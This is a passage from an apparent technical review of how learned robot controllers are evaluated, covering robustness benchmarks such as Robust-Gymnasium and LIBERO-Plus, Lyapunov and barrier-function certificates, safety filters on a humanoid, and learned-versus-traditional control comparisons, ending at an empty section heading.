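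In practice, researchers measure the controller's return against an adversary they have trained, and training may not find the most harmful disturbance. A high return can therefore result from either a robust controller or a weak adversary.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose controller A scores 100 on any drone whose mass is within 20% of nominal and 0 beyond that. Controller B scores 80 on any drone within 50%. If every error in the tested range is equally likely, their scores are:

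| Largest error tested | A, average | B, average | A, worst case | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 22% | 91 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 25% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 50% | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

For errors up to 20%, A has both the better average and the better worst case. If the test extends to 22%, A still has the better average but B has the better worst case. The largest error each controller tolerates, which is a kind of margin, is 20% for A and 50% for B, whatever range the researcher tests. A company that weighs every drone to within 5% should choose A, while one whose parcels add up to 40% to a drone's weight should choose B.

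Zouitine and colleagues found similar reversals in trained controllers. Their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, a forerunner of the larger Robust-Gymnasium, varies up to three physical parameters of six simulated robots over wide ranges. For example, the torso of the four-legged Ant can have from less than a third to nine times its nominal mass. They trained controllers with five methods on five of the robots, with ten training runs each, and tested them on a grid of fixed parameter values. In the table, 0 is the score of TD3, a standard method trained only on the nominal robot, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains for the worst case. Each column is scaled separately.

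| Method | What it trains for | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | the nominal robot | 0 | 0 |
| domain randomisation | the average robot | 0.52 | **1.68** |
| M2TD3 | the worst robot | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| RARL | an adversary that disturbs the dynamics | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | an adversary that disturbs the commands | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation had the best average score on all five robots, while M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on four. Scores on some robots varied too much between training runs to be conclusive, but the ranking clearly reverses on Ant. Domain randomisation scored 1.65 on average and 0.06 in the worst case there, M2TD3 scored 1.00 on both, and no standard deviation exceeded 0.27. On three of the robots, RARL had a better worst-case score than TD3 but a lower average.

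The ranking changed again when each method was tested against its own adversary. NR-MDP scored higher than RARL on four of the five robots, although its static worst-case score was lower on all five. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the two methods this way, because their adversaries have different powers.

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar contrast when noise is added to a robot's commands. A method without robust training had a good average return, but its return fell drastically in the worst case.

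All these scores depend on $\mathcal{P}$, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019) notes that researchers commonly choose both the training set and the test environments by hand. Its cart-pole experiment uses three pole lengths for training and three unseen variations for testing. The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ matters most for a worst-case score, because a single extreme robot can determine it. In the example above, extending the range from 20% to 22% cuts A's average by 9 points and its worst case by 100.

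### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often evaluate robust methods in one-off environments, which can be narrow or overfitted to the proposed algorithm. Their benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, has more than sixty tasks in eleven groups. The tasks include simple games, mazes, walking robots, robot arms and hands, a humanoid, tasks with safety constraints, and tasks for several cooperating agents.

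The user then adds a "disruptor", a program that interferes at one point in the loop. An observation disruptor alters the measured state or the reward. An action disruptor alters commands before the robot carries them out. An environment disruptor alters properties of the robot, such as the length of its torso, or of its surroundings, such as the wind. Disturbances can be random noise, changes chosen by an adversary, or shifts in the robot or its surroundings. They can occur at every step or occasionally, and during both training and testing or only during testing. Not every task supports every combination.

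Gu and colleagues tried ten existing methods on selected tasks:

| Methods | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| standard: PPO, SAC | noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 on a running robot's measurements or commands | PPO's reward fell as noise increased, especially if training had been noise-free; SAC's also fell |
| robust: OMPO | gravity varying between 9.8 and 19.6 m/s² and wind varying by 20%, or a changing body shape | reward fell well below its level in steady conditions |
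| robust: RSC, ATLA, DBC | a door's distance and handle height changing together, or an object's position and colour | RSC was the most robust |
| safe: CRPO, PCRPO | noise of 0.15 or 0.3 on a walking robot's commands or on the safety cost the algorithm sees | CRPO deteriorated quickly; PCRPO did better with noise than without |
| multi-agent: MAPPO, IPPO | noise on measurements, commands or rewards | both deteriorated, but MAPPO less so when only some agents were disturbed |

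In a further test of the safe methods, adding noise of 0.3 to the robot's measurements reduced the reward of both CRPO and PCRPO, so PCRPO's robustness to noisy commands did not extend to noisy measurements.

Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as an adversary. It read the robot's state and reward and returned a false state for the controller to act on. With disturbances limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, it reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise in the same range. Attacks every 100 steps did more harm than those every 500. Nobody had trained the language model to find the most harmful disturbance, so PPO's score against it is not a worst case.

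These results show that existing methods are fragile, but not how fragile. Gu and colleagues report returns as curves without a table of values, and use only three training runs per single-agent method. Most of the tests also apply the disturbance throughout training, so a low reward can mean either that the noise prevented the controller from learning or that the controller learned well but cannot tolerate the noise. PCRPO's improvement shows that noise during training can even help.

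The noise levels are also hard to interpret physically. A standard deviation of 0.1 on every measurement means about 6 degrees for a joint angle and 0.1 metres per second for a forward speed, and one error may matter much more than the other. All ten methods are learned, so the results include no comparison with LQR or MPC, which safe-control-gym can test under disturbance.

### A push test for one humanoid

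Some researchers still devise tests for a single paper instead of using a standard suite. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an MPC controller on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, one tuned by hand and one whose model and objective were adjusted automatically using recorded runs.

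As the robot walked, it received sideways pushes of 18 newtons, each lasting 0.1 seconds, at 12.00, 12.75 and 13.55 seconds. At 13.05 seconds it also received a twist of 8 newton-metres for 0.06 seconds. Over six trials, the learned version reduced the peak error after a push by 4.8% and the average settling time from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds.

The comparison is fair because both controllers had the same planning horizon, constraints and low-level tracking, but it shows little about how robust either is in absolute terms. Each push delivers 1.8 newton-seconds, enough to change the speed of a 35-kilogram robot by about 5 centimetres per second. Both controllers recovered, so the test did not establish how strong a push would knock the robot over. A score from another paper would not be comparable if its pushes were stronger or came at a different point in the stride. Cai and colleagues have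 released their code, so others can repeat the test. Increasing the push until the robot falls, as Turchetta and colleagues did with gain and delay, would give a number that is easier to compare.

### Changes of camera, lighting and layout

Controllers that use cameras face disturbances that tests of mass or friction don't cover. Some of these controllers are vision-language-action models, which also follow written instructions. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, but many succeed in about 95% of runs, so the standard test hardly distinguishes between them.

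*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways: the fixed camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on the same benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent. The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the last two from the 2026 paper.

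| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 74.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 68.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 69.0 | 31.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 |

The newer models are much more robust. After a change of starting pose, π0.5 succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 6% for its predecessor, π0. However, a model with a good overall score can still do poorly under particular disturbances. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all of LIBERO-Plus and 96.2% with altered starting poses, but only 60.9% with altered cameras and 58.4% with altered layouts.

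Fei and colleagues investigated the causes of some of these results. LIBERO-Plus moves only the fixed camera, so models with a second camera on the robot's wrist keep one familiar view. When the fixed camera was altered, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 56% of runs, and the version without one succeeded in 10%. In the layout tests, several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was in a new place. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects would be.

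The camera score combines changes of very different sizes. Some move the camera 1% further away, others double its distance, and others move it by up to 75 degrees around the scene. LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels based on how often four models succeed at them, so a level does not correspond to a physical tolerance such as "up to 10 degrees".

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses physical steps instead, varying eleven properties of the robot's hardware and setup at five levels each. At the lowest level, the fixed camera is twisted by 2 degrees or moved by 5 degrees around the workspace; at the highest, it is twisted by 25 degrees or moved by 50. Across eight models and all the faults, success fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4% at the lowest level, 76.7% at the middle and 50.9% at the highest. At the middle level, moving the fixed camera reduced success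 the most, to 44.8%.

Models that rank higher on the standard tasks do not always rank higher on disturbed ones. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.0% of undisturbed runs and 49.7% of disturbed ones, while CogACT succeeded in 94.0% and 58.3%. The overall score depends on the choice of disturbances. Ten of the 22 affect camera images and two affect the surroundings, so images count five times as much as surroundings.

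Success rates can also miss changes in how the robot moves. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting measures of behaviour alongside success.

### Whether robustness carries over

The LIBERO-Plus results suggest that robustness to one disturbance does not always predict robustness to another. Ranking the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested by their success under each disturbance gives a rank correlation of 0.79 between camera changes and image noise, but −0.12 between camera changes and changes of starting pose. Models that coped well with camera changes also tended to cope well with image noise, but success under camera changes did not predict success from an unfamiliar starting pose. These figures are only indicative because the sample is small and several of the models are versions of OpenVLA.

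Newer models also differ in which disturbances they handle well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GR00T N1.7 did better than FastWAM with altered cameras, by 64% to 45%, but much worse with altered starting poses, by 38% to 72%. Even disturbances that all affect the model's input images can have very different effects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses less than 2 percentage points to changes in lighting, background or image noise but 79 to changes in the camera's position.

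A more direct test is to compare versions of one model that differ in training but not in design. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had further training on LIBERO-Plus's disturbances. Averaged over all levels, success rose from 59% to 79% with a moved camera, from 70% to 87% with a twisted camera, and from 87% to 92% with a different lens. This robustness to visual changes did not carry over to the other eight faults, which leave the images unchanged and include errors in the calibration between camera and arm. On each of those, the two versions were within 2 percentage points of each other.

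A model can also appear robust because it ignores the disturbed input. Fei and colleagues found that rewriting the instructions hurt performance relatively little, so they removed the instructions altogether. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before. When the researchers instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object.

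Cui and colleagues found that noise of up to 50 millimetres in the arm position reported to OpenVLA-OFT had almost no effect on the model, and they suspect this is because it locates the arm by sight. When they added 20 millimetres of the same noise to the position used by the low-level controller that moves the arm, success fell from 96% to 47%. Researchers therefore have to report which part of the system receives a sensor error as well as how large the error is.

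In tests by Chen and colleagues, noise on the reported hand position cut every model's success by about half or more. With the most severe loss of position readings, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 7% of its normal success. Cui and colleagues tested similar disturbances and found that OpenVLA-OFT did as well as usual on one group of tasks, even with the reported position fully corrupted. Differences between the trained versions, or in how each team corrupted the readings, might explain the conflict. Until it is explained, neither result is a reliable guide to how the model would handle a faulty sensor on a real robot.

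Real robots can also face several disturbances at once. No formula like the disk margin covers combined disturbances to cameras and instructions. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT and found that the success rate was consistently lower than it would be if the two disturbances' effects were independent.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026) went further in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* by comparing individual runs. They defined 400 test cases, each with a fixed task, starting state and set of disturbances. The disturbances affected the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, motor commands and instruction. They tested six models under each disturbance separately, then under all six disturbances together.

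At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 13.5% of cases. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one, perhaps because some disturbances offset each other. The share of cases passed in the combined test was therefore only 0.25 percentage points higher than the share passed in all six separate tests, even though the outcome differed in more than a quarter of cases. Another model, VLA-JEPA, had passed every separate test in 75% of the cases it failed under mild combined disturbances.

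Some of these differences could be due to chance, because three of the models, including VLA-JEPA, choose their commands partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for those three and found similar rates of both kinds of change, but a model that succeeds or fails at random would also produce similar rates each time. OpenVLA-OFT does not choose its commands at random, so randomness in them cannot explain its result.

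## Proofs and safety filters for learned controllers

A test covers only the cases researchers run, however many disturbances they combine. A controller that has finished 1,000 test runs without hitting a wall could still hit it on the next one. A proof can rule out that collision if it covers the next run and the robot behaves as the proof assumes.

Those assumptions are that the equations of motion match the robot to within a stated error, the measurements are accurate enough, and the commands arrive on time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main kinds of proof, which engineers call certificates. PPO and similar methods do not provide a certificate, so engineers who want one must analyse the trained network or put a protective layer around it.

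### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

With a learned controller $\pi$, a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like quantity that proves stability, usually decreases only in some neighbourhood of the target, so the certificate has to state where. Engineers choose a level $c$ and prove that

$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } 0<V(x)<c.$$

A robot that starts in the set where $V<c$ can never leave it, because $V$ would first have to rise to $c$. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction, the starting states from which the robot converges to the target. If the set also lies within the position and speed limits, the same proof shows that the robot never breaks them.

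Under disturbances, the robot converges only to a neighbourhood of the target. Suppose each step cuts a drone's distance from its hover point by 10%, but a gust can add 1 centimetre. The drone ends up within 10 centimetres of the point, because at that distance the 10% cut equals the centimetre a gust can add.

A computer cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so verification software bounds the change in $V$ over whole regions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes a method that certifies a region around the target, then adds one ring after another until a check fails. Such checks are slow even for small systems. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), proving the decrease condition for a two-dimensional quadrotor took one to two hours on a CPU and five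 to eight minutes on a GPU.

Simplifying the model makes the check easier but changes what it proves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for the same kind of quadrotor, in which a small neural network replaces the equations of motion. A successful proof holds for that network, and extending it to the quadrotor's own equations would require a bound on the difference between the network and those equations.

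### A barrier for the braking robot

A control barrier function $b$ describes a safe set by a number that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The certificate is a proof that, in every safe state, the motors can carry out some command $u$ for which

$$b\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-\kappa)\,b(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The robot may use up at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its remaining margin in one step, and a robot with no margin left may not lose any.

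A safety filter enforces this condition while changing the learned controller's command $u_{\text{des}}$ as little as possible:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-\kappa)\,b(x).$$

If the learned command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, a valid barrier is the distance $D$ to the wall minus the stopping distance, $b=D-v^2/4$. Suppose that it receives 50 commands a second and that $\kappa=0.1$. At 2 metres per second, the limits are:

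| Distance to wall | $b$ | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 | any command |
| 1.4 m | 0.4 | coasting, or any braking |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | braking at 1.0 m/s² or harder |
| 1.0 m | 0 | full braking only |

At 1.2 metres, $b$ is allowed to fall from 0.2 to no lower than 0.18 in one step. Coasting would lower it to 0.16, because the robot covers 4 centimetres per step, while braking at 1.0 metre per second squared lowers it only to 0.18. If the learned controller commands the robot to speed up, the filter brakes at 1.0 instead, but it does nothing if the controller is already braking at 1.5.

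The distance $D$ alone is not a valid barrier. At 0.8 metres and 2 metres per second, $D$ shrinks by 5% in the next step whatever the command, so the condition holds and the filter allows every command, although the robot can no longer stop in time. The condition first fails at 0.4 metres, where the brakes are far too weak to restore it. Finding a valid barrier takes one line for this robot, but Schoellig and colleagues note that it is difficult for nonlinear systems in general.

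### Reachability and fallback plans

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly. It starts from the states that break a limit and works backwards in time, marking every state from which no commands can avoid them. The unmarked states form the largest safe set, which for the braking robot is where $b\ge 0$. The usual method stores a value at every point of a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the cart-pole needs $10^8$ points, the two-dimensional quadrotor $10^{12}$, and a full drone with twelve state variables $10^{24}$.

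Forward reachability checks a finished controller instead. The software starts with a box of initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the robot could reach. If that set never touches an unsafe region, the controller is safe when started from any state in the box. The computed set is always somewhat larger than the true one, so if it touches an unsafe region, the controller may still be safe.

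A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set in advance. At every step it looks for a plan of $T$ commands that begins close to the learned command and ends somewhere known to be safe:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad c(x_i,u_i)\le 0,\quad x_T\in\mathcal S_f.$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state and $\mathcal S_f$ is a small invariant set, such as the states in which the robot is standing still away from obstacles. If a safe plan begins with the learned command, the filter passes that command on. Otherwise it applies the closest command that does begin a safe plan. Model predictive shielding is a simpler method that simulates one fixed fallback, such as full braking, and switches to it whenever the learned command would make the fallback fail.

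A short plan can limit the robot's speed. The braking robot needs one second, or 50 steps, to stop from 2 metres per second. If the plan covers only 25 steps and must end at a standstill, the filter would limit the robot to 1 metre per second, even in an empty hall. A longer plan removes this restriction but takes longer to compute at every step.

### The numbers a certificate gives

One measure that certificates provide is the size of the certified set. This doesn't convert directly into a violation rate, which also depends on where the episodes start. If 90% of a test's starting states lie in the certified set and the model is correct, at least 90% of the episodes will be free of violations. The other 10% may be just as safe, since failing to prove a state safe doesn't show that it is unsafe. Two controllers with identical violation rates can therefore have certified sets of very different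 sizes, and the one with the larger set may only be easier to analyse.

Engineers can also measure how often a filter intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the command unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions on the same controller. The share of commands altered in operation also depends on how much time the robot spends near its limits. A low share could mean that the learned controller rarely issues dangerous commands, that the task is easy, or that the filter misses dangerous commands, and the violation rates would differ in each case.

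Two further numbers are the performance lost to the certificate and the time needed to compute the certificate. They measure the tradeoffs of certification rather than how safe the robot is.

### What verification software can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for software that verifies control systems, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe that category's eighth round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published in July. Four programs, all running on the same hardware, worked on 12 benchmark systems. For each system, they received the equations of motion, the trained network, a set of starting states and a requirement. They had to prove that the requirement held for every starting state or find a run that violated it.

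The systems are small. A pendulum has two state variables, and the largest systems, an aeroplane and a quadrotor, have twelve. No network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the requirements cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Some systems come with several controllers or starting conditions, which the table counts separately:

| Program | Problems listed | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
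|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Sasaki and colleagues do not intend their results as a ranking, and each team chose which problems to enter. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether immrax proved or disproved the requirement for one system, which involves controlling a rigid body's attitude.

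The quadrotor shows how much an undecided result depends on the software. Three tools tried to prove that the same controller brings it to a set height and holds it there for the rest of a five-second run. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full starting set, although its simulations suggested that the controller works. It succeeded only when the range of each of the six varying starting values was cut to a hundredth of its width, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

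The cart-pole has only four state variables but was harder, probably because its controller updates so often that approximation errors build up. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the original volume, and CROWN-Reach left it undecided. Nobody solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft.

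Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to check a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to check one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

Changing the assumptions can also reverse the result. The pendulum's controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next. Three programs that modeled this timing proved that the pendulum swings into the permitted range within half a second and stays there until one second has passed. Another program, immrax, modeled the command as updating continuously and found a run in which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are correct for the timing they model, but only the first applies to a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds.

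According to Sasaki and colleagues, the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, though JuliaReach became much faster on several of them. A walking humanoid, with dozens of state variables and feet that strike the ground, is well beyond the range of these problems, so engineers use safety filters for such robots.

### A filter on a walking humanoid

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues put a barrier filter on a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026). The learned controller had already been trained to respect limits on joint position and torque and to keep the robot's ankles apart, using a safe reinforcement learning method that randomly ends training episodes when the robot breaks a limit. The filter enforced those limits too, along with limits on joint speed and on contact between other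 body parts. One version of the filter minimises the change in motor torques, and the other minimises the change in acceleration.

Each version walked for about a minute on the real robot. The table gives violations per second, summed over all joints:

| Limit | Learned controller alone | With torque filter | With acceleration filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
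| torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92% with the torque filter and 87% with the acceleration filter, but almost all of the reduction was in torque-limit violations. The torque limit is the easiest to enforce because it applies to the filter's own output, and capping the command would also enforce it. Joint speed depends on how the robot responds. The torque filter reduced joint-speed violations slightly, but they were more frequent with the acceleration filter than with no filter. In simulation, the controller had 3.14 violations per second without a filter and none with either filter.

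Muraccioli and colleagues' analysis predicts such a gap between simulation and hardware. If errors in the model change a joint's acceleration by at most $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the filter reacts. If $\bar\delta=5$ radians per second squared and $\lambda=10$ per second, the joint could exceed its limit by up to 0.5 radians per second. The model error is close to zero in simulation, but the real robot's weight differed from that of the manufacturer's model by over 8 kilograms, more than 10% of its weight, and the team could correct this only approximately.

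To test whether filtering made the robot walk worse, each controller was run in 200 simulated trials with the same set of random starting conditions. A trial ended when the robot fell, broke a limit by more than a small tolerance, or reached 60 seconds. When the robot was commanded to walk fast on flat ground, every unfiltered trial ended in a violation, 84% at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, and the median trial lasted 2.59 seconds. With the two filters there were no violations, and the median trials lasted 2.96 and 3.10 seconds.

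However, every filtered trial ended in a fall. When the researchers let the unfiltered robot continue after violations, it stayed up about as long as it did with the filter. The filter kept the robot within its joint limits until it fell, but staying upright was not one of the constraints. A score based only on constraint violations would therefore be perfect despite the falls.

On uneven ground, the median trial lasted 10 to 11 seconds with or without a filter. Joint violations ended 79% of the unfiltered trials. Falls ended 42% to 53% of the filtered trials, and since very few trials reached 60 seconds, about half of the filtered ones must still have ended in a joint violation. On this terrain, the filter failed to find a command that satisfied all the constraints at a rate of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. When this happens, the safety guarantee no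 longer holds, and the robot switches to damping its joints or to the unfiltered controller with capped torques.

The braking robot shows how such conflicts arise. The filter's formula for position limits does not include motor strength, which is a separate constraint. With $\lambda=10$ per second and the formula's standard damping, it limits acceleration to $25D-10v$. At 2 metres per second and 0.8 metres from the wall, the robot may coast. At 0.7 metres, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, but its brakes can deliver only 2.

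Each of the filter's calculations took about 0.35 milliseconds, well within the 2.5 available between commands. The filter also reduced performance only slightly where the learned controller behaved well. On a seven-joint arm moving between two targets, the filtered paths stayed within half a millimetre of the unfiltered controller's normal variation.

### Planning with a learned safe set

A safe set can also be part of the controller. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) combines MPC with a neural network that estimates how fast a robot arm can move, in a given posture and direction, and still stop without hitting anything. Standard theory requires the last state of every MPC plan to lie in an invariant set. A learned set is only approximately invariant, so the arm may reach a state from which no new plan satisfies the requirement.

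Their main method, receding-constraint MPC, therefore requires some state in the plan, not necessarily the last, to lie in the set. As the arm moves and that state gets closer, the controller tries to replace it with a later one. If it cannot, the arm brakes to a stop. Parallel-constraint MPC tries the requirement at each step of the plan and keeps the solution that stays safe longest.

The team first compared methods on 400 simulated reaching tasks with an exact model. Plain MPC, without a safe set, failed almost 70% of them when it planned 15 steps ahead. Planning 45 steps ahead, with a wide enough safety margin on the learned safe set, receding-constraint MPC failed fewer than 2%. A controller that had to end every plan at a standstill never failed, but its objective was always more than 30% above the best achievable value, compared with 15% to 18% for the methods with a learned set.

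The researchers then tested the controllers with errors in the arm's model. In a task where the arm had to reach past a window-shaped obstacle, they randomly changed the inertia of its links by up to a set percentage and ran 100 simulations at each maximum. The controllers do not account for such errors, so the researchers added a small margin by slightly widening the joint limits and shrinking the obstacles in the simulator. Failures generally increased with the size of the error, and plain MPC did worst. With errors of up to 10% and small margins, the receding and parallel methods had about 10% fewer failures than plain MPC and the methods that use the learned set only at the end of the plan. The standstill controller was again the safest and the slowest to reach its target.

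The proof assumes an exact model and a safe set with the required properties. Neither assumption held in this test, so the proof does not cover these results. The safe set still helped, but the evidence for that is a failure count, which is subject to sampling error like any other test result.

### When the assumptions fail

A certificate can fail without warning. Suppose the braking robot's filter assumes the brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second squared, but they are worn and deliver only 1.5. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from the wall, $b$ is zero, so the robot counts as safe. The filter commands full braking, but the robot still hits the wall at 1 metre per second.

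Filters that rely on learned models or representations can fail in additional ways. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) constructs a system in which a safe run and an unsafe run give the filter identical compressed signals. The barrier condition holds throughout both runs, and no monitor that uses only those signals and the commands can tell the two runs apart.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the equations of motion from recorded data and builds a barrier on them. When no command meets the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition by $\epsilon$, which protects only the larger set $b\ge-\epsilon/\kappa$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.1$, this set includes states from which the braking robot hits the wall at 0.6 metres per second. To allow for uncertainty, the filter also subtracts a margin from every entry of the predicted state. Lowering the predicted distance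 makes the filter more conservative, but lowering the predicted speed increases $b$ and makes the state appear safer.

Defenders of certificates can reply that the assumptions behind them are explicit, so engineers can test each one separately. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that a filter specify which constraints it enforces, what it assumes about sensing and dynamics, how quickly it must respond and what computing resources it needs. For example, measuring a few stops before each shift would reveal the worn brakes. On the humanoid, engineers could compare predicted and measured accelerations to check whether the error stays below $\bar\delta$.

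Lunardi and colleagues sampled 100,000 states near the edge of each learned set and looked for commands that would keep the arm inside. They found none for 0.7% to 0.9% of the states. Parallel-constraint MPC requires only a weaker condition, which failed for 0.02% to 0.07% of the states. On the real arm, 8% of control cycles overran their 10-millisecond limit, which the team attributes partly to unoptimised code.

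Such tests are useful only if engineers can measure the assumed quantity independently of the filter. For the system in *Latent Safety Filters*, that would require an additional sensor, such as an external motion-capture system. A measured violation rate also depends on the assumption that the robot will work in conditions like those of the test. That assumption is harder to check, because researchers rarely write down which conditions count as similar.

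## Comparing learned and traditional controllers on equal terms

Delay margins, violation counts and certified regions can each measure a learned and a traditional controller on the same scale. But one controller may score better because it had an advantage, such as a more accurate model, more simulated practice, more tuning or a view of the path ahead.

### A simulator for both communities

The main attempt at a common test bed is safe-control-gym, which Yuan and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2022. It uses OpenAI's Gym interface, the usual way to connect a reinforcement learning algorithm to a simulated task, so existing algorithms run on it unchanged. At the start of each episode, it also supplies the equations of motion, the quadratic objective and the constraints as formulas that software can differentiate.

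Users can randomise the starting state and physical properties such as the length of the pole. They can add noise, steps or impulses to the commands or measurements, and apply external forces to the robot. A configuration file stores these settings, so another team can test its own controller under the same disturbances.

### What the first comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared LQR with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and with GP-MPC, a form of MPC that learns. GP-MPC starts from a nominal model and uses data to predict both the model's errors and how uncertain those predictions are. The researchers gave it a model with parameters overestimated by 150%, but on the cart-pole it still behaved almost exactly like an LQR with the true parameters.

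Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with about a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the model it started with, so the comparison does not measure how fast each method learns from scratch. The advantage also matters more on a real robot than in simulation. Their simulator ran 10 to 20 times faster than real time, so 1,000 seconds of experience took a minute or two. A real cart-pole would need about 17 minutes of running time, plus someone to set the pole upright after every fall.

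On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and a safety filter based on a learned barrier function needed far fewer examples than PPO with a "safety layer", another learned filter, to learn to respect constraints. After training, all three violated the constraints for a similar share of the time. Plain PPO also improved, but did not match GP-MPC or the barrier filter. In another test, the drone had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted area. GP-MPC followed the path less accurately to stay inside the area, while PPO with the safety layer was poor at balancing accuracy against staying inside.

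When the pole's length differed from the expected length, LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than the methods without a model. Domain randomisation over pole lengths made PPO more robust. RAP, an adversarial training method, performed well with noise on the commands, the type of disturbance its adversaries had produced in training, but less well with an unexpected pole length.

These results are now five years old, and Yuan and colleagues give two caveats. They did not try to find the best settings for each algorithm, and they note that larger batches of data would have made PPO's training steadier. They also ran GP-MPC at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which may have let command noise build up between corrections. GP-MPC's result under noise therefore reflects the lower frequency as well as the method.

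The suite gives every controller the same robot, constraints and disturbances, but leaves users to decide how to tune each controller and how much prior knowledge to give it. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, uses the suite to compare model-free reinforcement learning methods. This avoids the problem of unequal models, but cannot show how those methods compare with traditional control.

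### Three kinds of unequal access

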